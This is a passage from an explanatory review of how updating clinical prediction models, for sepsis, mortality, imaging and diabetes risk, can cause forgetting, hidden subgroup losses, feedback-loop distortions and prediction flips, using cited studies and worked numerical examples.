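| South | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.662 | 0.744 |
| Midwest | 0.847 | 0.863 | 0.661 | 0.731 |
| West | 0.846 | 0.860 | 0.669 | 0.732 |
| Northeast | 0.853 | 0.877 | 0.677 | 0.722 |

Protection against forgetting makes little difference for mortality and much more for phenotyping, which suggests that the phenotyping model forgot more. These figures don't measure forgetting directly, however, because King and colleagues tested each updated model on patients from Boston and from the new region, then reported the average of the two scores. A low average could mean that the model got worse on Boston patients, that it did poorly on patients from the new region, or both.

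In the phenotyping task, the model's AUROC in Boston was 0.763 before it was updated on patients from the South. After plain fine-tuning, its average AUROC across Boston and the South was 0.662. If its Boston AUROC had not fallen, its AUROC in the South would have been 0.561, barely better than chance for patients it had just trained on. That is hard to believe, so the model very probably did forget, though how much is less clear. Protection against forgetting raised the average by 0.082. This means protection raised the AUROC in Boston by 0.164 if the whole gain came from Boston patients, but by only 0.082 if both groups gained equally.

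The same average can also hide a loss. The mortality model's AUROC in Boston was 0.836 before the update, and the average after plain fine-tuning on the South was 0.848. If the AUROC in the South were 0.88, perhaps because deaths there were easier to predict, the AUROC in Boston would have fallen to 0.816 even though the published score went up.

King and colleagues also tested two models that made a new prediction every hour. One predicted how much longer a patient would stay in intensive care, choosing among ten ranges. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.33 in Boston before any update. After plain fine-tuning, the average fell to between 0.04 and 0.10, depending on the region, and the best models protected against forgetting reached only 0.18 to 0.23. The other model predicted death within the next 24 hours. After an update on the Northeast, its average AUROC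 was 0.864 with plain fine-tuning but 0.839 with ordinary replay, so trying to prevent forgetting appears to have hurt performance in that case.

### A series of different text tasks

Much larger losses appear when the task itself changes. Zeng and colleagues built MedCL-Bench, a set of ten biomedical text tasks, and trained language models on them one task at a time, in eight different orders. The tasks include answering questions about research articles, checking health claims, finding drug interactions in text and labelling COVID-19 papers by topic. The table gives the range across the eight orders for T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters.

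| Method | Average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end | Backward transfer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19–36% | −58 to −32 |
| EWC | 41–56% | −34 to −17 |
| Equal penalty on every parameter | 52–70% | −24 to −5 |
| Replay | 58–64% | −16 to −5 |
| GEM | 67–74% | −7 to −1 |
| Adapters | 72–73% | Not reported |
| Joint training on all tasks | 75–77% | Not applicable |

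With plain sequential training, the model lost an average of 32 to 58 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks. EWC prevented some of this loss, but in every task order it did worse than a simple penalty that treated all parameters alike. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the opposite on handwritten digits. The clinical result may not hold for every version of EWC.

Replay and GEM stored only five examples per task. Armstrong and Clifton found that methods of this kind improved when they could store more, so replay's accuracy of 58–64% is probably well below what it could reach with more storage. Adapters came within about four percentage points of joint training, and their results hardly varied with the order of the tasks. However, the software was always given the identity of the task, so it could load the right module, and a hospital model may not have that information.

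Replay also took four to nine times as much computing as plain sequential training, whereas joint training took about twice as much with T5-base and six times as much with the largest model. Joint training is the better choice if a team is allowed to keep all its old data and the datasets are as small as these. Its advantage would shrink if the team had to repeat it every time a new task arrived.

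Using a larger model reduced forgetting for some methods but not others. Zeng and colleagues repeated one task order, with shorter training, on two Qwen models, which have a different design from T5. Moving from T5-base to the Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters raised final accuracy from 23% to 41% for plain sequential training and from 30% to 45% for EWC, but lowered it from 68% to 60% for adapters and from 69% to 38% for GEM. With 4 billion parameters, EWC and replay improved clearly, GEM recovered to 56%, and joint training reached 78%. Four billion parameters is still small by current standards, so the experiment can't show how the largest language models would behave.

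Hospitals also can't use these results to estimate how much a sepsis model would forget. Most of the tasks involve scientific literature, and none involves estimating a patient's risk. Zeng and colleagues also limited each task to 1,000 training examples. Most importantly, they changed the question at every step, while a hospital that updates a sepsis model usually keeps the same question and applies it to somewhat different patients.

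### Medical images and clinical writing

Some of the largest losses of earlier abilities in clinical models come from imaging. In *Stable-Drift*, Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest CT scans from one hospital, then updated them on scans from a second. The networks were Swin, a transformer (the design behind most language models), and ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The table shows the share of patients each classified correctly.

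| Training | Swin, first hospital | Swin, second hospital | ResNet-50, first hospital | ResNet-50, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital only | 94.2% | 88.2% | 93.2% | 88.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the second | 51.8% | 95.3% | 71.6% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning with random replay | 92.2% | 90.7% | 87.3% | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning with selected replay | 92.5% | 93.8% | 88.1% | 89.3% |

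With plain fine-tuning, Swin gained seven percentage points at the second hospital and lost 42 at the first. Replaying a random sample of about a tenth of the first hospital's images prevented nearly all of that loss. The researchers' own method ran a trial update first, then stored for replay the images whose internal representation in the network had changed most. This mainly helped the networks learn from the second hospital's images and added less than one percentage point at the first.

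The result is harder to interpret because about 60% of patients at the first hospital had COVID-19, compared with about 10% at the second. A network that labelled every patient free of the disease would be right for about 40% of the test patients at the first hospital and 88% at the second. Theofilou and colleagues adjusted the training to counter this imbalance, but Swin may still have learned to diagnose COVID-19 too rarely. If so, a lower threshold could have restored some of its accuracy at the first hospital without retraining, though accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the loss came from the threshold. Plain fine-tuning also made ResNet-50 worse at classifying patients from the hospital it had just trained on, so something other than forgetting must have contributed to its loss of accuracy.

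The loss was smaller for chest X-rays. In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect 14 findings, first on MIMIC-CXR and then on CheXpert, both large public collections of X-rays. The model's AUROC on MIMIC-CXR was 0.752 before the update. Afterwards it was 0.645 with EWC, 0.707 with learning without forgetting (which penalises changes in the model's predictions) and 0.740 with separate adapters. The losses stated in the article for the first two methods, 0.133 and 0.072, are larger than the 0.107 and 0.045 calculated from its AUROCs.

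In this experiment, the adapters kept more of the old ability but performed worse on the second collection, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.823 for learning without forgetting. The adapters also needed a separate component to identify which collection an X-ray came from, and it was right only about 65% of the time. Kavitha and colleagues used a single random seed. They also did not test plain fine-tuning, so their results are more useful for choosing between protective methods than for estimating how much an unprotected model would forget.

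EWC may do better when researchers adapt it to the type of model. *Prompt-Aware Adaptive Elastic Weight Consolidation for Continual Learning in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a version for models that combine images with text. This version protects parameters according to whether they handle visual, spatial or medical information. Across five imaging datasets, it reduced forgetting by up to 17.58%, which is useful, but most of the forgetting remained.

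A language model that learns to write better radiology summaries might become worse at a more general skill, such as following instructions about what to include. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) reports a remedy that needs no old training data. The researchers merged a clinical language model, GatorTronLlama, with a general one trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by setting each parameter to a value between those in the two models. In tests that included writing radiology and discharge summaries, the merged models kept their clinical knowledge and still followed instructions. This method only works if both models have the same structure, and a hospital can't use it on a model it bought without access to the parameters.

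### Why the size of the loss varies

The more the new data contradict the old, the more a model has to unlearn. This may explain why phenotyping suffered more than mortality prediction in King and colleagues' experiment. Death rates were similar, at 13% in Boston and 11% in the South. But 32% of the Boston patients had a recorded diagnosis of coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), compared with 4% in the South, and 19% had one of diabetes without complications, compared with 0.7%. Differences that large among intensive care patients probably have more to do with how hospitals record diagnoses than with how sick their patients are. If so, the same patient could have a diagnosis on record in Boston but not in the South, whereas a death would be recorded as a death in both places. A model that learned one hospital's recording practices would then be wrong about diagnoses at the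 other.

Hospitals also differ in how often they take some measurements. Staff in the Northeast recorded patients' level-of-consciousness scores about once every two hours on average, while staff in the Midwest did so less than half as often. A model that relies on frequent scores has to use other signals when those scores are scarce.

Researchers can test the effect of similarity more directly by altering the data. In *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning*, Babendererde, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) trained a model on clean microscope images of prostate tissue, then on images with added dark spots, blood cells or brightness, and tested it on clean images again. They repeated this at several strengths of alteration and with photographs of faces. In a separate experiment, they used federated learning and altered the images at a growing share of the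 participating sites. The performance losses in the two experiments rose and fell together, with an average correlation above 0.94. When they combined moderate amounts of both kinds of change, the model did better than with either alone, possibly because a model that has already learned from varied images has less to unlearn when the data shift again.

The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the form of the answer. Zeng and colleagues found that performance fell most on labelling papers with several topics at once, and less on answering multiple-choice questions and identifying relationships between drugs, genes and diseases. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because they counted a paper as correct only if the model got every topic right. A model that forgot one topic out of three would get no credit for the other two. The choice of measure also matters in hospital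 data. At San Diego, the sepsis model's PPV fell by six percentage points at a fixed threshold, a loss that would look quite different if measured by AUROC.

Some types of model forget faster than others, but no type is consistently safest. In Theofilou and colleagues' experiment, plain fine-tuning reduced the transformer's accuracy at the first hospital about twice as much as the convolutional network's. Armstrong and Clifton found that the networks that learned a new task in the fewest passes through the data also forgot earlier tasks faster and more completely. They trained every network for the same number of passes, so the fast learners may have kept changing long after they had stopped learning anything useful. Stopping each update earlier might have reduced forgetting.

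Forgetting also depends on how much of the network the team allows to change. *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) describes tests on networks that outline organs and diseased tissue in gynaecological scans. When the researchers let only the middle layers adapt, the networks kept most of their earlier ability but learned little from the new scans. Letting more layers adapt improved performance on the new scans but sharply increased forgetting.

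All of these experiments used neural networks, so their figures can't be applied to the decision-tree models that many hospitals use.

Finally, how much a model forgets depends on the order of its training data. In MedCL-Bench, changing only the order raised the final accuracy of plain sequential training from 19% to 36%. In the South Korean experiment, replay helped much more when the team started with the largest hospital. Zeng and colleagues recommend testing every method in several orders, because a single order can make a method look much better or worse than it is. A vendor can run this test on stored data before deciding how to update its model, even though it can't choose the order in which hospitals become customers.

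## Why can a loss on an earlier task go unnoticed in a hospital?

After updating a model, a hospital may check it by calculating one overall score on recent patients. That score can hide a large loss in a small group of patients. The check also relies on patient outcomes, which may be late, missing or altered by the model's own alerts. Silent degradation is a loss of performance that no routine check detects and no user reports. Zeng and colleagues call such losses after an update "silent regressions".

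### A better average with more missed cases in one group

Suppose a health system has 1,000 sepsis cases in a year. Of these, 950 come from a newer population, such as patients at a large hospital that recently joined, and 50 come from an earlier population, such as patients at a small rural site. An update raises the model's sensitivity in the newer population and lowers it in the earlier one.

| | Newer population (950 cases) | Earlier population (50 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
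|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before the update | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity after the update | 84% | 50% | 82.3% |
| Missed cases before | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Missed cases after | 152 | 25 | 177 |

The overall figure is correct, since the new version misses 23 fewer cases in total. But at the rural site it misses 25 cases, up from 10. Each population affects the average in proportion to its number of cases, so the four-point gain in the larger population adds 3.8 points to the overall figure, while the 30-point loss in the smaller one subtracts only 1.5. Sensitivity at the rural site could fall to 4% before the overall figure dropped below its old value of 80%.

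Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, examined what happens to patient groups when a team updates models according to overall performance. They used records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on data from 2013, ran them on patients from the next ten years, and recalibrated them whenever software detected that overall calibration had worsened.

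Men had about ten times as many operations as women. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved calibration more for men, so in later years the gap between the sexes was wider than it would have been with the original model. The updates did not make predictions for women worse. Updating also narrowed some gaps. For readmission, it brought the difference in accuracy between men and women back to nearly its original size. An update guided by the average can help or harm a smaller group, and looking only at the average won't show which has happened.

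A team can also miss a loss by watching the wrong measure. The updates to the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration to their initial levels or better, but lowered its sensitivity below the initial 69%. This was probably because readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of cases to 7.3%. Recalibration would then lower the predicted risks, so fewer patients would reach a fixed alert threshold. A hospital that tracked only accuracy and calibration would have seen an improvement while the model flagged a smaller share of the patients who were readmitted.

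### Testing only on new data

Teams commonly set aside part of the new data and test the updated model on it. If the new data in the sepsis example came only from the large hospital, the test would give a sensitivity of 84% but include no rural patients. Similarly, a model retrained and tested on summer admissions could pass and then fail on influenza patients in winter.

Some methods for continual updating come with a mathematical guarantee, but Feng and colleagues warn that it often covers only average performance over several years. The updated model may still be worse than the original for a particular group or during a particular period.

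*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, recommends that teams repeat every test from before the first deployment whenever they refine a model. This would catch many losses on earlier tasks, but it requires the old test data, which a hospital that bought its model may never have had.

Even a careful comparison can check only the groups that the data identify. Public Health Scotland calculates the SPARRA score every month for almost everyone in Scotland. The score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months, and general practitioners use it to decide who needs extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) compared the existing version 3 with a new version 4 across age groups, levels of deprivation and the four patient groups for which version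 3 had separate formulas. Version 4 generally ranked patients better across these groups. But privacy rules kept patients' locations out of the data, so the researchers couldn't check whether version 4 was worse than version 3 in rural areas.

Privacy rules prevented the team from taking the trained model out of the secure computer system where they had built it, so the model had to be trained again elsewhere before release. The team compared the retrained model's AUROC and calibration with the original results, but these overall figures could still match if the two models differed only for a small group of patients.

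### Too few cases to be sure

A hospital that does check the earlier population separately may have too few cases to draw a conclusion. The usual approximate 95% interval for sensitivity is

sensitivity ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of patients with the outcome. With 50 sepsis cases and a sensitivity of 80%, the interval is plus or minus 11 percentage points, or from 69% to 91%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 3 points takes about 680 cases. At 50 cases a year, the rural site would need almost 14 years to collect them.

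The fall from 80% to 50% in the example is large enough to detect with 50 cases, because the interval after the update runs from 36% to 64%. A fall to 70% is much harder to detect. The model would catch 35 of the 50 patients, with an interval from 57% to 83%, which still includes 80%. If the loss were real, the model would miss five more cases a year at the site, without statistical proof that anything had changed. Running both versions on the same patients gives a more sensitive comparison, but it requires keeping the old version available.

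These numbers are realistic for hospital data. The silent trial of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals included 1,049 sepsis cases, so a group that contributed 5% of them would have had about 52. Even the veterans' data contained few events for some groups. The 2013 test set had roughly 34,000 operations, but only about 2,600 were on women, and probably fewer than 30 of those women died. Davis and colleagues estimated that the mortality model's sensitivity was 9 points higher for women than for men, but the interval ran from 23 points lower to 22 points higher.

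Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 groups at the 95% level and the update has harmed none of them, it should still expect about one to show a significant change by chance. Staff who know this may dismiss a real loss as a false alarm, especially if the overall figure has improved.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital can count missed cases only once it knows which patients had the outcome, which takes a year for SPARRA. If an update made the score worse for some patients, GPs would receive about a dozen more monthly rounds of scores before Public Health Scotland had complete outcomes for the first round.

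Some bad outcomes never appear as the event a model was designed to predict. In the data that Liley and colleagues used, 57,183 of the 1.14 million recorded events were deaths without an earlier emergency admission that year. Counting those patients as "not admitted" would have treated their deaths as good outcomes and taught the model to give low scores to people at risk of dying suddenly at home. The researchers therefore counted both deaths and emergency admissions as events.

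The model can also influence whether clinicians record an outcome. Feng and colleagues describe an update to an intensive care model for delirium, a state of acute confusion. The diagnosis is partly subjective, so the people assessing patients had to work without seeing the model's predictions. Sepsis diagnoses could be influenced in a similar way, since an alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and consider sepsis. Without an alert, the doctor might treat the patient for pneumonia and never record sepsis.

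A model looks better than it is when doctors don't record the diagnosis in patients it missed. At the rural site, the updated model catches 25 of 50 sepsis cases. If doctors never record sepsis in 15 of the 25 patients it misses, the records will contain only 35 cases, and the measured sensitivity will be 71% instead of 50%. With so few cases, the confidence interval runs from about 56% to 86%, so the hospital could not rule out that sensitivity was still 80%.

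### Treatment that makes a good alert look wrong

Hospitals use predictions to prevent bad outcomes, but preventing them makes the model harder to evaluate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If clinicians respond to an alert with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure never falls, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

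Suppose 50 patients will go into septic shock unless they get early treatment. The model raises 100 alerts, 40 of them for these patients, so its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 40%. Treatment then prevents shock in 20 of the 40. The records now contain 30 cases of shock, and the model flagged 20 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 67% and its measured PPV is 20%, although the model hasn't changed.

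Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect for a model whose true performance stayed constant. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and measured PPV by about 65%. The bias grew as treatment prevented more of the predicted outcomes. A hospital that trusted these figures could replace a useful model.

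The hospital could also accept a worse version. Suppose it uses the same records to test an update that no longer flags the 20 patients in whom treatment prevented shock. The records show that these patients never had shock, so the update appears to have removed 20 false alarms. Its measured PPV rises from 20% to 25%, and its measured sensitivity stays at 67%. But if similar patients arrive after the update, the new version will flag only 20 of the 50 who need early treatment, while the old one flagged 40, so sensitivity will have halved even though the test showed an improvement. A real update is unlikely to drop exactly those 20 patients, but retraining tends to make the model flag fewer patients like them because the training data label them as patients without shock.

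Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how many outcomes the alerts prevented and adds them back. In the example, adding back 20 cases restores the PPV to 40%. The estimate depends on knowing how well the treatment works and on having measured everything that affects both treatment and outcome. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Feng and colleagues point out that the best statistical solution would be to withhold predictions from a random group of patients, but this could deprive those patients of a useful warning.

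### Retraining on altered outcomes

When a team retrains a model on records that its earlier predictions have distorted, the new version can reproduce the distortion. Version 3 of SPARRA went into use in 2012–13, and Liley and colleagues developed version 4 from records covering 2013 to 2018. If version 3 gave high scores to patients with a certain risk factor, and GPs responded with care that prevented some admissions, version 4 could then treat the risk factor as harmless. Replacing version 3 with version 4 might take away the extra care that had kept those patients out of hospital.

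The researchers suggest showing GPs the higher of the two versions' scores. This protects patients when version 4 underestimates their risk, but it makes ranking and calibration slightly worse overall and requires keeping the old version running.

Predictions can also bring about the outcome they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model that helps decide who should receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital requires at least 10%, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients, even if ECMO has since improved and could have saved some of them. The model appears accurate because its predictions keep coming true. *When accurate prediction models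 yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes how a deployed model can harm patients without any decline in its measured performance. It also finds that when a model becomes worse at ranking patients, this may be a sign that using the model helped them.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated updates under a similar feedback loop. They used data from 31,269 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to predict death. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death, as if doctors had trusted the prediction and given palliative care instead of treatment. The simulation used the altered outcomes in the next update.

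The models started with a false-positive rate of 20%, meaning they wrongly flagged a fifth of the patients who survived. As a logistic regression model was repeatedly updated, its false-positive rate on a test set with unaltered outcomes climbed, while its AUROC stayed roughly flat. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but more survivors scored above the alert threshold. The researchers reset the threshold after each update to bring the rate back to 20%, but this didn't work because they set it on data in which many false alarms now counted as correct predictions.

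The rate rose fastest when each update took a single training step on only the newest data. Refitting on only the past year of data also led to one of the fastest rises. Using all the data, including the original training set, slowed the rise the most. Earlier research had found that refitting on the past year worked best after Beth Israel changed its record system in 2008. A hospital that refits this way to keep up with change may therefore become more vulnerable to feedback, as well as to forgetting.

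Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. In its basic version, doctors always believe the model and every wrongly flagged patient dies. The false-positive rate generally rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes used their own judgement. The researchers also tried updating the model without some or all of the patients it had flagged. Leaving out all of them worked best, although the model then had few new examples of the patients it was meant to identify.

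In 2023, Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate the effects of acting on predictions. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (Gotkine, 2023) reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90%, so the loss meant more false alarms. A hospital that checked only sensitivity would have missed it.

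Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model can make another perform worse. A model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers created it after a model for acute kidney injury was already in use. When both models were introduced at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A team that updates one model may have no reason to check the other, which can belong to a different department or vendor.

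In these simulations, models get worse because they learn from altered outcomes, whereas ordinary forgetting can happen even when the new data are correct. Both problems can cause the same loss of an earlier ability, and some of the same remedies may help. Adam and colleagues suggest that EWC could slow the feedback loop by protecting what a neural network learned from the original data.

### Missed alerts

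Clinicians notice false alarms because they see the alert and then find that the patient is well, but a patient the model misses triggers no alert. A doctor who later diagnoses sepsis may not know that the model was supposed to flag it, and has even less reason to suspect that last month's version would have done so. The hospital normally runs only one version, so it has no record that the model's classification of that patient changed (a "prediction flip").

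The missed cases are also spread out. At the rural site, the update causes 15 more missed cases a year, or about one every three and a half weeks, probably under different doctors on different shifts. The model had always missed some patients there, so another miss might not seem unusual. Across the health system, missed cases fell from 200 to 177, so most staff would have good reason to think the update had worked.

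Good clinical care can also hide the loss. If the updated model misses a deteriorating patient but a nurse notices and calls a doctor in time, the patient recovers and nobody files an incident report. The hospital then loses a chance to find the fault before it affects a patient whose deterioration staff don't notice in time.

### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Davis and colleagues describe a case of dataset shift early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when sepsis alerts from a live model rose by 43% and a hospital temporarily turned the model off. Clinicians could easily notice the extra alerts, but they would have been less likely to notice if the model had stopped flagging a small group of patients.

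A drop in performance after an update can also come from a software fault. If a new version reads a laboratory result in the wrong units, its predictions will be wrong even if training went well. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* distinguishes such technical errors, which can follow a change in data standards, from wider changes in patients and practice that may require a new model. Running both versions on correctly formatted earlier records also helps to identify the cause. If the new version does as well as the old one on those records but fails on live patients, the cause is more likely to be the data feed or dataset shift than forgetting.

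Public recall statistics rarely show whether devices fail less often or their failures go unnoticed. Among AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023, manufacturers had recalled 5.8%, and 5.2% had reported adverse events, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to recognise.

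The causes recorded for device recalls are broad. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* found that the five most common causes accounted for 86% of recalls of AI devices, or 64% without the categories "other" and "under investigation by firm". About 22% of the recalls therefore had no clear cause on record. Even a specific label such as "process design" would not show whether retraining had made a model lose an earlier ability.

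MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events, has similar limits. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports into 27 main types of device problem, one of which covers software, including AI. At that level, a model that could no longer recognise influenza patients would be in the same category as a program that crashed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that it is unclear how well the database captures problems particular to AI.

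These statistics don't show whether forgetting has occurred in a live hospital model. Individual recall notices and event reports might contain more detail, but only if someone had noticed the loss, connected it with an update and compared the model versions from before and after it.

Forgetting in the strict sense is probably uncommon in today's hospitals. Few manufacturers reported retraining in the FDA review described earlier, and most known updates to hospital prediction models were recalibrations. Also, many hospital models are regression or tree models, which teams usually refit from scratch.

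The lack of reports adds little to that case, because many things can keep a loss from being reported. Suppose hospitals recognise and report one in 20 cases of forgetting. If ten cases occurred, there would be a 60% chance that none was reported. The true reporting rate is unknown, and few researchers can estimate it. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining.

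## Can an update cause harm when average accuracy does not fall?

An update can cause harm even if the new version is as accurate as the old one. The new version may make errors on different patients, and what clinicians have learned about when to trust the model may no longer apply. The evidence on individual patients comes from simulations with stored data, while most of the evidence on users comes from experiments with non-clinical tasks.

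### Equal AUROC, different patients

Suppose a hospital updates a sepsis model that triggers an alert when a patient's score reaches 50. The table shows how each version scores the same four patients.

| Patient | Sepsis? | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80 | 30 |
| B | Yes | 30 | 80 |
| C | No | 60 | 60 |
| D | No | 10 | 10 |

Patients A and B have sepsis, and patients C and D don't, so there are four pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. Both versions rank three of the four pairs correctly, which gives each an AUROC of 0.75. The old version wrongly ranks B below C, while the new one wrongly ranks A below C. Both catch one of the two sepsis cases and raise one false alarm, so their sensitivity and PPV are also equal. But the new version catches B and misses A, whom the old version caught.

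A and B are both prediction flips, because their classification changes although their data do not. The flip rate is

flip rate = patients whose classification changes / all patients

which here is 2/4, or 50%. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Patient A is a negative flip, and B is the reverse, a positive flip.

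The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91% among 10,000 patients, the update may have corrected 100 errors and introduced none, or corrected 600 and introduced 500. Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by training the new model to match the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old model got right.

If patients A and B are equally ill and equally treatable, the update does no net harm, because it misses A instead of B. It does harm if A's sepsis is more dangerous, or if the negative flips mainly affect one group of patients. A flip can also mislead staff who are already treating the patient. If the hospital installs the update during A's stay, A's score drops from 80 to 30, and a nurse could mistake the drop for recovery.

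### Why equally accurate models disagree

Models that fit the same data about equally well can still give some patients different predictions, which researchers call model multiplicity. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on medical images, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, networks in the same set did not differ significantly in accuracy, except for two trained on abdominal CT scans. Yet the share of images on which at least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% for one set trained on blood cells to 50% for one trained on breast ultrasound.

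Two networks picked at random would disagree less often than that. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two training runs of a well-calibrated network disagree, on average, about as often as each one is wrong. By that rule, two versions with 85% accuracy would disagree on roughly 15% of patients. Some of the networks treated as equal may also have been less accurate than others, with too few test images to prove it. In one breast ultrasound set, accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points.

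Changing to a larger network reduced disagreement when it also raised accuracy. On chest X-rays, accuracy did not rise (83.0% before the change and 82.8% after), but about 5% of the X-rays moved between the group on which all 50 networks agreed and the group on which they disagreed. For some patients whom every smaller network had classified correctly, the result now depended on which larger network the hospital used.

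The choice of training patients affects a logistic regression model's predictions, although random starting values normally don't. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, then refitted it on 500 random resamples of the data. With 40,830 patients, the refitted models gave someone whose original predicted risk was 20% a risk between about 15% and 25%. With only 500 patients, the range was about 0% to 80%, although 95% of the AUROCs lay between 0.77 and 0.82. A hospital that refits a model on a few hundred recent patients could therefore change individual predicted risks drastically with little change in the AUROC.

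Similarly accurate models don't always disagree severely. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied predictions of reoffending and found that such models agreed much more than they would in the mathematical worst case. When the models disagreed, giving each prisoner the lowest predicted risk worked well. For a sepsis alert, the cautious choice would be the highest predicted risk, as Liley and colleagues suggested for SPARRA, but this would cause more false alarms.

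### Retraining a diabetes model as new data arrive

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured flips over a series of clinical updates. It used four public US datasets with about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 people under 20, most of them children, who had type 1 diabetes and wore continuous glucose monitors. A logistic regression model predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, meaning more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL lasting at least three hours.

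The researchers split each dataset into six chronological batches, with each patient in only one batch. They compared four strategies, testing each version on the next batch and, separately, on a fixed tenth of the patients. The arbitrariness score in the table reflects how often models refitted on resampled data disagree about the same case, so lower is better. The ranges cover separate analyses by sex, age, household income and caregivers' education.

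| Strategy | Training data | AUROC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | The original data only | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Last batch | The most recent batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random subset | A sample of all earlier batches, about the size of one batch | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Full retraining | All earlier batches | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Retraining on the last batch was hardly better than never updating the model. Retraining on the random subset, which was about as large as one batch, gave a higher AUROC, so the variety of patients mattered as well as their number. Full retraining was clearly more stable than retraining on the subset but did not have a higher AUROC, so a team that compared only AUROCs would have had no reason to prefer it.

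Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Bilionis and colleagues called a patient's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped between consecutive versions. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, and 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones. The difference by caregivers' education was smaller, at 5.1% for lower education and 4.4% for higher.

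Some of these differences amount to very few children. If half the 496 participants were girls, the gap between the sexes would be about two children, and the gap between equally large age groups would be about seven. Each dataset had 99 to 181 participants, so an average batch had only 17 to 30, which may partly explain the poor results of retraining on the last batch. A large health system could have thousands of patients in its latest batch.

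The model was also weak. Its best AUROC was 0.65, meaning it ranked about a third of pairs wrongly, so a flip often replaced one unreliable prediction with another. Bilionis and colleagues did not report negative flips separately, so it is unclear how many of the changes were corrections. A stronger model might flip less often, but each negative flip would remove a prediction that clinicians had more reason to trust.

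The study's averages only partly support its conclusion that last-batch retraining consistently widened the gaps between groups. Compared with full retraining, last-batch retraining produced a larger gap in sensitivity between older and younger children (17 percentage points versus 12) but a smaller one between boys and girls (13 versus 16).

The researchers also tried withholding predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. In several datasets this removed many unstable predictions, but it affected some groups more than others. The model withheld predictions in more than 10% of weeks for 8.4% of lower-income patients and 5.3% of higher-income patients. Patients whose predictions were often withheld would have depended more on a clinician finding time to review their data.

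### When a better model makes the team worse

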